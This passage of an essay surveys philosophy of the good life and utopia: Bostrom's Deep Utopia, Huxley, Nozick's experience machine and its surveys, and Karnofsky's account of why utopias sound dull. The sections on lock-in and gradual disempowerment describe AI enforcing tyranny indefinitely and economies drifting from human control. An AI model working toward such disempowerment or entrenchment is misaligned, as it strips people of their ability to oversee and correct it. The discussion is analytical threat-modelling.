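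More ordinary versions are convincing. A wedding guest who reads out a speech written by an AI lets the couple down even if the speech is very good, because they wanted her to have thought about them. Robots that perform a community's rituals do not continue its traditions. A grandmother may have hoped that her descendants would remember her, which only they can do. Alexander worries that superintelligence might discover which religion, if any, is true, and so make worship something like filing taxes. That would threaten purposes that depend on faith, but not the wish to remember a grandmother.

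Bostrom expects many quiet values to become more important once the urgent problems have gone, and he thinks people should then care more about them. Honouring an ancestor or giving one's life a beautiful shape seems a minor concern while there is injustice to fight and pain to prevent. He compares such values to stars, which people cannot see in the daytime because the sun is too bright.

### Interest, fulfilment, purpose and meaning

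A life full of pleasure, art and friendship might still seem to lack something. Bostrom therefore examines four things people could miss, and treats them separately because a utopia could have some without the others.

A life can lack *interestingness* even if the person living it is never bored. Chace retells Bostrom's example of Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired his mind so that he delights in carving perfect chair legs. Peer has carved hundreds of thousands of them without getting bored, but his life is profoundly boring. If this judgement is right, people who cure their boredom by editing their minds would still have to change what they do to make their lives interesting.

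People who live very long lives might also run out of interesting things. Bostrom is unsure whether anyone could exhaust all possible art, and suggests that people who run short could learn to notice finer differences. They could also ration their discoveries. He told Bi that ignorance might become a scarce commodity, saved for special occasions like a rare champagne. Adults already encounter less novelty than babies do, and most do not find this tragic. And some pleasures hardly depend on novelty. Bostrom's example is a cup of tea, which may be as good at age 200 as it was at 100.

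How interesting a life is also depends on the scale of comparison. Readers of *Deep Utopia* may never do anything that stands out among eight billion people, let alone in a civilisation that fills a galaxy, but each can still be the best storyteller at a family dinner. A society can keep changing even when it has no problems left. Bostrom compares life there to a kaleidoscope, which produces new patterns from fixed rules, and he recommends looking for the best trajectory rather than the best state.

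*Fulfilment*, in the sense of developing and using one's abilities, seems fairly likely to survive in utopia. Hammerton reports that AI could design tasks that stretch even greatly enhanced minds. A reviewer quoted by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias asks whether fulfilment can "get full". It wouldn't have to in a plastic utopia, where a pianist who had mastered the instrument could give herself more fingers and become a beginner again. But then she would have no fixed potential to fulfil, and it would be less clear why she should develop one ability rather than another.

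*Purpose* is harder to preserve. Bostrom describes it as something worthwhile that a person has to work at over time, using several of her abilities, but a person with a superintelligent assistant hardly ever has to do anything. Artificial goals and other people's wishes give her some purposes, but these are rarer or less serious than feeding a family.

*Meaning* depends most on the theory one accepts. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life orients a person towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. If an AI would have produced the same value anyway, human effort adds nothing, so by Metz's standard a deep utopia lacks a crucial ingredient of meaning. Bostrom answers that people there could still love and appreciate the good, with better opportunities to do so than anyone has today, and asks why that should not be enough.

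Bostrom then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose must take up much of a person's time and energy and reach beyond her everyday life. Chace credits this idea to Metz, but Hammerton's scholarly review credits it to Bostrom. A nun who spends her life in prayer could satisfy both conditions without producing anything. Hammerton accepts that the theory is plausible and that life in utopia could be highly meaningful under it, but he objects that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its rivals.

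Pleasure, the appreciation of beauty and freedom from suffering would therefore survive in full, and people could have far more of them than now. Friendship and family ties would survive too, but would involve less practical help. Interest, fulfilment and purpose would take new forms, as would meaning if Bostrom's theory is correct. People might lose the experience of being needed. Alexander cannot see how anyone in a deep utopia could make a unique and interesting contribution that directly affects many living people, and he consoles himself that most people don't do so now. That is only a partial consolation, because a great many people now help an elderly parent out of the bath or pay the rent for somebody who could not pay it alone.

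Bostrom suggests that immense pleasure might make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton replies that we can't tell without an account of how to weigh different sources of value against each other, which Bostrom does not provide. Without one, two readers could agree on every fact about the nurse's life in utopia and every value in it, but still disagree about whether she is better off.

### Why Bostrom skips safety and politics

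According to Bostrom, three practical problems stand in the way of a solved world. People have to make AI do what they intend, keep one another from using it for war and oppression, and work out how to treat digital minds that may deserve moral consideration. He told Clearer Thinking that he set these problems aside to ask "What then?" He also said that most of our time should go into making sure we reach that world.

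The assumption isolates the question of value. Bostrom rules out, for example, a dictator who would seize an idle society's machines, so that readers can judge the idleness itself. His comparison with a particle accelerator is apt, because physicists pump the air out of an accelerator to keep stray molecules out of the way of the particles they want to study.

He also hopes the book will prepare whoever makes the important choices he expects, whether a government, an AI laboratory or humanity as a whole. They would need to consider everything he left out as well.

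### Objections and replies

If people can alter their minds, those who miss having a purpose could stop missing it. Alexander notes that technology could also supply the feeling of meaning directly, as some drugs already do. The natural objection is the case of Peer and his chair legs, since he has exactly the feelings he wants and his life still seems to have gone wrong. But people will accept this objection only if they think a life can fail by a standard outside the person's own mind, and otherwise they will think Peer has solved the problem.

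People could also give up the desire for purpose without deceiving themselves. Bayesian Investor points out that Bostrom briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and considers this a stronger argument than Bostrom's main ones. If the attachment was a mistake all along, someone who edits it out is correcting an error. But Bostrom's readers would first have to decide whether it was a mistake, and they can't judge that by how content they would be afterwards.

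Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values in human life depend on work, which has traditionally been a means of self-realisation. This is hard to believe if "work" means a paid job, because it implies that volunteers and retired people have lives without meaning, but more plausible if it means effort that achieves something of use. The latter is close to Metz's view, which Bostrom discusses, so the dispute is over whether loving the good can replace producing it.

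Other critics think Bostrom asks about the wrong beings. In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis calls it a fantasy that humans with much the same biology and desires as their ancestors would rule a solved universe. She expects that they would want to change, and that a plastic utopia would contain mostly new kinds of minds. Hanson says on Overcoming Bias that he is far more interested in what vastly more capable creatures would do than in what somebody like him might do among them.

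This is a fair complaint about the book's coverage, but new kinds of minds would still face the problem of purpose. A person ten times as intelligent as any human would still be redundant if an AI were a thousand times as intelligent. Even the most capable AI would have little to do once it had solved every problem worth solving. Bostrom's question also matters to people today who might live to see such a world and would have to decide whether to become a different kind of mind.

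Hanson's complaint about values is harder to answer. He thinks Bostrom asks what people like Bostrom would want, by which Hanson means left-leaning academics in rich Western countries. Bostrom says little about honour, the joy of conquest, or having descendants as numerous as the stars. Some of these wishes would be hard to satisfy even in a solved world. A conqueror wants real victims, so willing actors would not satisfy him. The limit on population would prevent a patriarch from having endless descendants. Bostrom can reply that he set out to study values that he and his readers hold, but then he cannot claim to have found the basic constituents of human values in general.

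Hanson also finds it quite unlikely that creatures like us would stay rich, at peace and in full control of such a world for long. This does not refute the thought experiment, but if peace in a solved world would not last, concluding that life there would be wonderful does little to help someone decide whether to aim for it.

Some conflicts would remain in the scenario Bostrom describes. Status would stay scarce, as the two billionaires with their yachts illustrate. Smith adds that Bostrom mostly neglects class, and that owners who no longer need workers or soldiers may see no reason to share the wealth. Bostrom can rule out the worst of this by assuming good governance, but people who agree on fair government may still disagree about particular laws.

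Alexander thinks disputes over the rules of a deep utopia could make politics another source of meaning there. He takes an example from Bostrom, who suggests in passing that there could be zones without rescue machines for climbers who feel that Everest doesn't count unless they could really die there. Alexander asks what should happen when a climber falls into a crevasse and screams that she regrets her choice. She could agree on a safe word beforehand, but other climbers might want a zone without one, and somebody would have to decide whether to allow it.

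## Bad futures whose inhabitants are content

In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), people are hungry, cold and afraid of the police, so their society is obviously bad. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is a harder case. Its citizens are healthy and comfortable, have plenty of sex, and take a drug called soma when anything upsets them. Most are satisfied, yet readers usually consider the book a dystopia.

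A critic of the society in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* can point to its suffering, but hardly anyone complains in Huxley's *Brave New World*, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with it. The contrast is not perfect, since Huxley's government has to exile a few malcontents to islands, and torture finally makes Orwell's hero love Big Brother.

Huxley's *Brave New World* can be used to argue that the satisfaction of its members is not enough to make a society good. If it were, the society in the novel would be good, and it is not. The logic is sound, but the argument depends on why readers reject the society. The government breeds people for fixed castes and starves the lowest embryos of oxygen so that they will be stupid enough for their work. A reader who rejects the society because of these practices may not object to its members' contentment.

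In the novel itself, John, "the Savage", who grew up on a reservation reading Shakespeare, debates comfort with Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who run the world. John wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin instead of comfort. Mond replies that he is "claiming the right to be unhappy", and John agrees. Mond adds the rights to old age, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid and unspeakable pain, and after a long silence John claims them all. Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* quotes the exchange and inserts "Including typhoid!" in disbelief.

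John concedes too much. Real danger does require that something can go wrong, and freedom requires that people can choose badly, but a country can vaccinate against typhoid without banning Shakespeare. Mond ties the two together by arguing that only unstable societies produce great tragedies. Instability may be necessary for writing them, but people in a stable society could still read them. John could also have the right to be unhappy without being unhappy, if he were free to refuse soma and rarely wanted to.

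### The same argument with one person

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they desire. Neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you believe they are real. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

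His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If only the way life feels from the inside matters to how well it goes for you, then plugging in would be better for you than an ordinary life.
2. It would not be better for you.
3. Therefore something besides how life feels matters.

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug into the experience machine. People want to do things as well as experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine would also confine them to a world made by humans, with no access to any deeper reality.

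The machine has no castes or Controllers, so people who object to it cannot be objecting to tyranny. The thought experiment is mainly an argument against hedonism, the theory that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself, but it would count equally against any theory on which only mental states matter.

Most people's refusal does not prove the second premise, since most people could be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, most people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it really is valuable. The inference fails if something else explains their refusal equally well. One candidate is *status quo bias*, the tendency to prefer the present state of affairs because it is the present one.

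### Telling people they are already in the machine

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice. He asked American undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine a man telling them that their whole life has been a simulation, run by a machine meant for somebody else. They can return to their real life or stay. The man promises to remove their memory of the conversation if they stay (quoted in the McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine*, 2022).

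The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 46% of the students who heard nothing about their real life chose to stay in the machine. So did 87% of those told that they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50% of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

The prison version shows little, because Nozick meant the machine to be compared with an ordinary life, not a miserable one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13% who chose reality in that version, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. The other two versions are more informative, because far more than half should have left if people valued reality as highly as Nozick thought. De Brigard concludes that people favour whatever life they already have, so their refusal to plug in is no evidence that they value contact with reality. He still defended this view in *Reality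 Doesn't Matter* (2025), which adds that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning in them.

But each version had only 24 respondents, so chance alone could shift a result near 50% by 20 points in either direction. De Brigard also did not put Nozick's original question to a comparable group. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that people who leave the machine lose everyone they know. A woman might stay because she loves her husband, even though he is part of the program, rather than because she prefers the status quo for its own sake.

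If status quo bias fully explained the students' answers, nearly all of them should have stayed. Yet about half of those who knew nothing about their real life were willing to give up everything familiar for it. Some may just have been curious, but others presumably cared about what was real.

### Choosing for a stranger

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who got Nozick's version, 66 (84%) preferred reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as that the machine might break down.

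In his most careful version, the students advised a stranger called Boris. Without knowing it, Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, where he had nearly all his most enjoyable experiences. He must now choose one permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Of 77 students, 55% said the machine would be best for him.

Support for the machine rose by about 40 points between the two versions. Weijers (2018), in a set of conference slides titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 16 points of this rise to removing distractions from the story, 12 to asking about a stranger, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality. Only the last change deals directly with the status quo, although people are probably also less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. If these figures are right, status quo bias affects people's answers,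 but it explains less than De Brigard's argument requires.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris would enjoy life in the machine much more, so someone could believe that reality matters and still advise him to give it up for that much pleasure. Rowland therefore asked 81 people about a version in which both lives were equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality.

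According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this study is badly flawed because it didn't let participants answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Rowland has a good reply. He asked participants to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 thought the choice made no difference. Indifferent participants should also have split about evenly between the two options.

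The encyclopedia's other objection is more serious. When both lives are equally pleasant, a person gives up no pleasure by choosing reality, so even someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong. Rowland's result therefore supports Nozick's conclusion that people care about something besides how life feels, but it doesn't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

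People may value reality largely because other people are in it. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in an experience machine, and 42% thought it best to accept. He asked another 101 to imagine the same offer after all their family and friends had moved into machines of their own, and 68% thought it best to accept. In the second scenario they would never meet those people again whether they accepted or declined, so for many respondents reality was worth much less without their family and friends.

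A pleasure pill may be a better model of Huxley's *Brave New World* than an experience machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would use an experience machine, but 53% would take a pill that produced the pleasure without replacing the world around them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against comparing the two because someone on the pill still perceives the real world. That difference makes the pill closer to Huxley's soma, since a citizen on a normal dose still has a real job and real friends. If about half of people would take such a pill, readers who condemn Huxley's society cannot assume that everyone shares their dislike of artificial contentment.

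A person can be willing to take a pill without approving of a society that depends on pills. Kelly Inglis described a machine that gives everybody pure pleasure without even a simulated world, and only 5.3% of her respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve.

### Three ways to be stuck in a bad world

One person in an experience machine leaves the rest of the world as it was, but a whole society can get into a state that nobody can undo. *Lock-in* means that some feature of society has become practically impossible to change. In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

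Ord sorts these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. EA Forum's *Dystopia* gives examples of each kind.

Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the rules, but each obeys because the others would otherwise kill her. Competition over advanced AI could create a similar trap without any executions. Two countries might both prefer human officers to command their armies, but each might hand command to AI because the other side's AI reacts faster than human officers can. A treaty could let both countries return to human command if each could check the other's compliance and humans still had the authority to take command back.

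**A few people impose the bad future.** *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the standard example, and EA Forum suggests North Korea as a real, local one. Tyrants have always needed soldiers, officials and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI systems could do all these jobs, read every message and never desert. Tyrannies also often weaken when the tyrant dies, but a ruler could leave an AI with instructions to enforce his laws forever. If he ruled the whole world, no foreign country could take in refugees or help the opposition.

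A bad future can be one that most people want. In an example from Bostrom, cited on the EA Forum, people hand over more and more activities to AI agents and uploaded human minds until no conscious being is left. The machines may insist that they are conscious and that life is good, and a visitor could not easily tell otherwise. This could happen only if computers cannot be conscious or if competition eliminates the ones that are. In a less exotic scenario, people accept AI companions, endless entertainment and mood-altering drugs one at a time because they like each of them, and end up with lives they would once have considered empty.

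*Brave New World* belongs to two of these groups. A few Controllers impose the system, and most citizens want it because the Controllers have shaped their wants since before birth. Ord's division therefore describes what people want at a given time, and a dystopia could move from one group to another within a generation, or perhaps faster if an AI were very good at persuasion.

### Losing influence without a villain

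In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power or anyone planning it. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. This is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people. As AI replaces people, it weakens both the deliberate ways they influence society, such as voting, and the influence they have by being needed.

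Their clearest example is the economy. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Companies provide coffee because people want it and can pay for it, and most people can pay because they work. If AI does the work, people lose their wages, and threatening to strike gives them less power. Without large-scale redistribution, they also have less money to influence what companies produce.

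Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they cannot use force against everyone all the time. This has given even some autocrats a reason to educate their people and grant them rights. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to do so.

Culture has also depended on human beings, so an ideology that ruined its followers used to lose ground as their communities failed. If AI systems create ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea can spread widely even when it is disastrous for people.

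These losses make one another worse. For example, voters could tax AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, but the companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing voters and politicians.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may grow richer through shares or a basic income while a growing part of the economy serves purposes other than theirs. The authors compare this to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make more elaborate art and reach a wider audience than before but have little power in the states they live in. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to afford food, land and energy. Even then, virtual worlds and pleasant drugs might be cheap enough to keep poor people well entertained.

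Kulveit and colleagues argue that being unable to direct society's resources would be an enormous loss of human potential even if the quality of life did not fall. Someone who would happily enter the experience machine may disagree, but even she should want people to keep some power, because people without any influence cannot protect their own comfort. If the systems that run the economy one day have a more profitable use for farmland than growing food, people will not be able to stop them by striking or refusing to buy.

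### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it, because companies and countries that held back would lose to those that did not. This is convincing for a single company, but less so for an electorate. If AI caused mass unemployment quickly, it would anger people while they could still vote and the government still needed them. The danger is greater if people remain comfortable until they have lost their influence, because then they have little reason to object while they still can.

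*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and in a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI while humans gradually lose power. Wars, financial crises or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, which would give people time to act. If they did not use that time, the interruption would only delay the outcome.

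Governments may look after people for reasons other than needing them. Pensioners do little paid work, but democracies spend a great deal on them. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, while many other oil states never became one. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, so it may matter a lot whether people secure their rights before governments stop needing their labour. But neither case shows what would happen if a government needed nobody, because Norwegians still work and pay taxes, and most pensioners have children who do.

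A more hopeful reply is that everybody could have an AI that faithfully served them, warned them of what they were losing and negotiated for them. Kulveit and colleagues do not think that making AI systems do what their designers intend would be enough. An AI that serves a company will help it outcompete more cautious rivals. Loyal AI would help more if it let people make agreements that everyone could trust, because people could then hold back without falling behind. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

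### Comfort without coercion

Karnofsky argues that *Brave New World* makes a weaker case against comfort than it seems to. He points out that the novel heavily emphasizes sameness and lack of choice and describes the policies that enforce them. The state designs and raises all the children, and monogamy has vanished. On this view, readers are right to condemn the society, but much of their revulsion comes from seeing a government force everyone to live the same way.

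His example of romantic choice is weak. He thinks that it has disappeared too, and quotes a boy who complains that he once waited nearly four weeks for a girl, but she was evidently free to keep him waiting. The castes are better evidence of lost choice, because nobody chooses to have a damaged brain.

Removing the coercion from the novel would test his explanation. Suppose that its citizens keep their health, wealth and soma, but that parents raise their own children and nobody tampers with embryos. Anyone may read Shakespeare, refuse soma, or move to an island and come back, but most people still choose soma and light entertainment. If readers no longer mind this society, they were objecting to the coercion. If they still mind it, they object to how people there spend their lives, and they have to explain why the citizens should choose differently.

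The experience machine suggests that some readers would still mind such a future even if nobody were coerced. Nobody is forced to use the machine, and each person gets a different programme, yet 84% of Weijers's students turned down Nozick's version. Karnofsky thinks that, besides the coercion, Huxley's world repels readers because it lacks conflict and its people disparage basic parts of ordinary life, such as bad emotions. Giving the citizens more freedom would not necessarily change that.

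## Why described utopias put people off

Huxley meant *Brave New World* as a warning, but readers also recoil from utopias that their authors sincerely recommend. Karnofsky thinks this is because almost any society much better than ours will sound dull, homogeneous and alien when described in detail, however good it would be to live there.

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two* (1948), a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a planned community. He discusses it from Wikipedia's summary. Members work about four hours a day, can choose a new workplace every morning, and earn extra leisure by taking unpopular jobs. They have plenty of food and sleep, and spend their free time on music, literature, chess and tennis.

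Karnofsky admits that each of these features sounds like an improvement for most people. Yet he pictures fake smiles and somebody playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for, which is the *dull* part of his diagnosis. People get satisfaction from struggling with difficulties, friends often become close by getting through something together, and jokes are often at somebody's expense. So a reader who hears that a community has no serious troubles may also imagine weaker friendships.

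A described utopia sounds *homogeneous* because it gives everyone much the same day. Any detailed picture of daily life shows a particular way of living, which appeals to only some people and makes the others feel forced into it. When Karnofsky reads that the community raises its children together, he imagines having to be friends with everyone he dislikes.

Skinner's characters also treat personal thanks as taboo, because members should credit their achievements to the community. Few people would list thanking or being thanked among the things that matter most in life, but a place without them feels alien. Karnofsky thinks people value many things about their lives that they cannot easily name, so an unfamiliar society can seem to lack something.

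### Orwell on happiness and toothache

The complaint about dullness is older than *Walden Two*. George Orwell made it in "Can Socialists Be Happy?", which he published under the name John Freeman in the left-wing weekly *Tribune* just before Christmas 1943. Karnofsky dates the essay to 1948, but The Orwell Foundation's *Essays and other works* gives 1943.

Orwell thought Charles Dickens was almost the only modern writer who could make happiness convincing. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their dinner because for once they have enough to eat, and Christmas comes only once a year. Similarly, medieval songs celebrated spring because it brought green vegetables and fresh meat after months of salt pork. Descriptions of permanent happiness lack this contrast. Orwell compared most inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who "thinks happiness consists in not having toothache".

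Orwell wrote that people seem unable to describe happiness, "nor perhaps to imagine" it, without contrast. This could mean that writers need contrast to convey happiness to a reader, or that people need it to be happy at all. Only the second would be a problem for a real utopia. Orwell's wording leaves that possibility open, but his comparison with toothache does little to support it. Relief from a toothache wears off within days, yet people don't want the toothache back.

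Orwell wanted a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculosis would be unthinkable, and he did not conclude that socialists should keep some poverty for the sake of contrast. He thought the real aim of socialism was human brotherhood, and that happiness might always be a by-product. In the futures H. G. Wells imagined, war, ignorance, dirt, hunger and overwork have vanished. Orwell wrote that everybody wants to abolish these things, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in the result.

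### People like the parts better than the whole

Karnofsky later found the same gap in a survey. He collected utopias from existing writings, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate them through Positly, an online service that recruits participants. No complete utopia averaged 4 or more on a 5-point scale. But he reports that several individual properties scored 4.5 or more, including "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of discrimination by race or gender.

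Arithmetic could explain some of this gap. Suppose a utopia has ten features and 90% of people like each one. If people's tastes for them are unrelated, only 0.9^10, or about 35%, will like all ten. If a single disliked feature is enough to make someone reject the utopia, most people will reject it even though each feature is popular.

The three popular properties each remove something bad, while a complete utopia also adds instructions about how to live, which may be what people dislike. To test this, a pollster could ask people to rate the present world without hunger, violence and discrimination. If that complete world also scored 4.5, people would be objecting to the added instructions. If it scored much lower, something about judging whole worlds would be lowering the scores.

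Many respondents may also like a utopia whose average score is below 4. If 40% of respondents gave it 5 points and the rest gave it 3, its average would be 3.8. In *Profiles of an Ideal Society*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2022) found that most people in their samples from Australia, China, Britain and the United States converged on a few ideal societies: modern green, primitivist, futurist and religious. Someone who wants the futurist society may give the primitivist one only 1 point. Such disagreement fits Karnofsky's complaint about homogeneity better than the idea that people dislike utopias as such.

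The highest-scoring utopia in Karnofsky's survey lets people do anything that does not interfere with others, including buying and selling whatever they like and choosing their children's education. A utopia centred on government scored very badly, which surprised Karnofsky because most of his respondents were on the political left. In *What if AI development goes well*, Gillis takes the result as evidence that utopias with no room for different ways of life are unpopular.

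However, in the winning description everyone can also afford whatever they want and "feels happy, wealthy, and fulfilled". It is hard to give a low score to a world in which everyone is fulfilled by definition. A version without the happiness, wealth and fulfilment still came third, so freedom evidently had some appeal of its own. But readers could assume that there was enough of everything in that version too, because people who can do whatever they want presumably have enough money.

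The low scores do not show that people would be unhappy in these societies, or even that they prefer the present one. A score of 3.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how the same people would rate an equally brief description of their own country.

### A range from a world without cancer to constant bliss

Karnofsky concludes that writers who describe a utopia face a dilemma. If they emphasise freedom and leave daily life blank, readers can assume they would keep whatever they like about their own lives, but they have nothing to picture and find the vision uninspiring. Filling in the details makes the utopia seem dull, homogeneous and alien.

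He addresses this by offering several worlds that differ from the present to varying degrees, so that readers can look for one that suits them. The most conservative is today's world without cancer. Readers can improve it by removing other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger or racism, but it remains unexciting.

In the next world, everyone has good health and a comfortable income without working, and many people spend their time on art, games or science. One work of art, called a "song" there, takes its audience through about the first fifty years of a fictional person's life. The person marries, and many years later the marriage slowly falls apart. Soon after the divorce, the person walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune, and the work ends. People in this world still own property, compete, envy one another and fail.

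The third world is the same, except that meditation and similar practices have made nearly everyone much calmer, so failure hurts less and envy is rarer. Karnofsky thinks it already sounds a little duller and more alien. In the fourth and most radical world, everybody feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time. They might relive one perfect moment forever, never getting bored because they don't remember the earlier repetitions. He also imagines a world whose citizens choose among these four.

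In *Utopia links*, Karnofsky suggests television series such as *The Great British Baking Show* to get a feel for the second world. This is a good answer to Orwell, since a story can evidently have contrast without poverty or violence. The contestants care intensely about whether a cake will rise, and viewers share their relief when it does, although nobody will go hungry if it collapses.

The range also shows why no single description satisfies everyone, because each step that removes more suffering removes more of what readers recognise. Karnofsky expects every reader to find a satisfying point somewhere along the range, but this is only an expectation. Someone could find the second world trivial, the third numbing, and nothing between them attractive.

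Karnofsky quotes a less flattering explanation from Hanson. Hanson thinks people praise peace, prosperity and justice because it makes them look good, but their allegiance to such a world is "paper thin". In his view, they crave conflict in which they can rise above others, and they would have little excuse for it in a utopia. If he is right, people who expect to lose such conflicts should like utopias more than people who expect to win. The survey results Karnofsky reports do not settle this, because people could like the freedom-based utopia either because it leaves plenty of room for competition or because it would leave them alone.

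### Would the present sound any better?

One way to check whether a bad reaction comes from the description is to describe a familiar society in the same manner. Imagine a traveller's report on a rich country today:

> Most adults spend their days sitting in front of lit panels. They pay strangers to look after their small children, and many of the old live in separate buildings. Nearly everyone carries a device that records where they have been.

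Every sentence in the traveller's account is true, but the country sounds dull, homogeneous and rather sinister because the traveller left out things that residents know about, such as the jokes at work and the grandmother who visits on Sundays.

Karnofsky thinks most people living 1,000 years ago, or even 50, could easily have taken a description of today's world for a horrible dystopia. A reader commenting on Gillis's essay imagines explaining today's world to an educated medieval European, who would ask how a country could keep order without a king chosen by God, and why God had not punished so much lending at interest with floods and famines. These questions rest partly on mistaken beliefs, so they are a poor guide to whether the present is better. A modern reader's reaction to a future society may rest on similar mistakes.

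Such reactions can still have value despite the comparison. A medieval visitor might also notice how many people live alone, and find this sad without believing in divine punishment.

### The reversal test

Status quo bias, which may explain some of the refusals to enter the experience machine, could also explain why people dislike described utopias. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, devised a way to detect it. Their own example is a safe and affordable technology for raising human intelligence. The online forum LessWrong's entry *Reversal test* applies the test to lifespan:

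1. Someone proposes doubling the human lifespan from about 80 years to 160, and a critic answers that the consequences would be bad overall.
2. She then considers the opposite change, a reduction to 40 years.
3. If she thinks that this would be bad too, she is committed to the view that the present lifespan is better than either a much longer or a much shorter one.
4. She therefore has to explain why the best lifespan happens to lie so close to the present one.

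The fourth step depends on probability. A life could have many different lengths, but only a few of them can be *local optima*, meaning that a slightly longer or shorter life would be worse. Without a special reason, it would be a remarkable coincidence if human biology had settled on one of these.

The critic could object that careers, marriages and inheritance are all arranged around lives of 80 years. But people would presumably rearrange them around lives of 160 in time, so the disruption would be temporary and does not show that 80 is best.

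Bostrom and Ord have a second version for replies of this kind, the *double reversal test*. A lifespan example could begin with a new disease that threatens to take ten years off everyone's life. Doctors prevent the loss with a treatment that permanently adds ten years, so people still live to 80. Decades later the disease dies out, and people will live to 90 unless somebody intervenes. If the critic would not want doctors to shorten everyone's life to 80 again, she probably never thought 80 was the best length and may just have disliked the change.

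Some people who reject longer lives may be imagining decades of frailty. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My hobby running deranged surveys* compares two of its surveys about treatments to halt ageing, and notes that more people accepted when the question guaranteed lasting physical and mental health. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason to ask critics what they are imagining before accusing them of bias.

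Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a very strong consequentialist case for enhancing human intelligence. They accept that preferring the status quo is often justified, because people can often meet the challenge of the reversal test.

The test is harder to use on a whole society, because the one in *Walden Two* has no opposite, but a reader can still apply it to one feature at a time. If she thinks a four-hour working day and a twelve-hour one would both be worse than eight hours, she has to explain what is special about eight. The present amount of thanking is much easier to defend, because people decide every day whether to thank someone, and the habit would probably have faded if everyone were happier with less of it. Nobody has been able to adjust the human lifespan this way, so there is less reason to think its present length is close to the best.

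### When the reaction is worth heeding

Jonathan Swift probably meant readers to admire the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*. Orwell thought they led "a tepid sort of existence, hardly worth leading". They never quarrel, but they also feel no passion, avoid excesses of affection, and choose their mates on eugenic principles. Swift left out love as well as folly, so a reader who recoils from them has noticed a real loss.

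Inventors of utopias usually start with a list of evils and remove them, and they may not notice what else depended on those evils. They also design their societies around the values they remembered to list, so any value they forgot can disappear by accident. Readers may sense that the forgotten value is gone even if they have never thought about it.

A reader put off by a described utopia can look for the cause by imagining changes to it. In *Walden Two*, she might let members thank one another, raise their own children and complain to the counsellors who supervise the community's code of behaviour. If she then likes the society, she has found a fault in the plan. If she still dislikes it after changing everything she can think of, status quo bias becomes a more likely explanation, though the society may also lack something she values but can't name.

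Karnofsky discounts the reaction as evidence about the future, but he considers it "entirely justified" to resist a very different world that one has not reached step by step. He notes that many people now treat sex almost as casually as Huxley's characters do, which would have horrified earlier generations. But hardly anyone forces monogamous people to change, and he thinks the results have been more good than bad. A change that sounds terrible when everyone makes it at once may be fine when some people try it and others refuse.

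People who approve after going through every step are better informed than a reader reacting for the first time, but they may have forgotten what they gave up.

### Expecting a good future to be frightening

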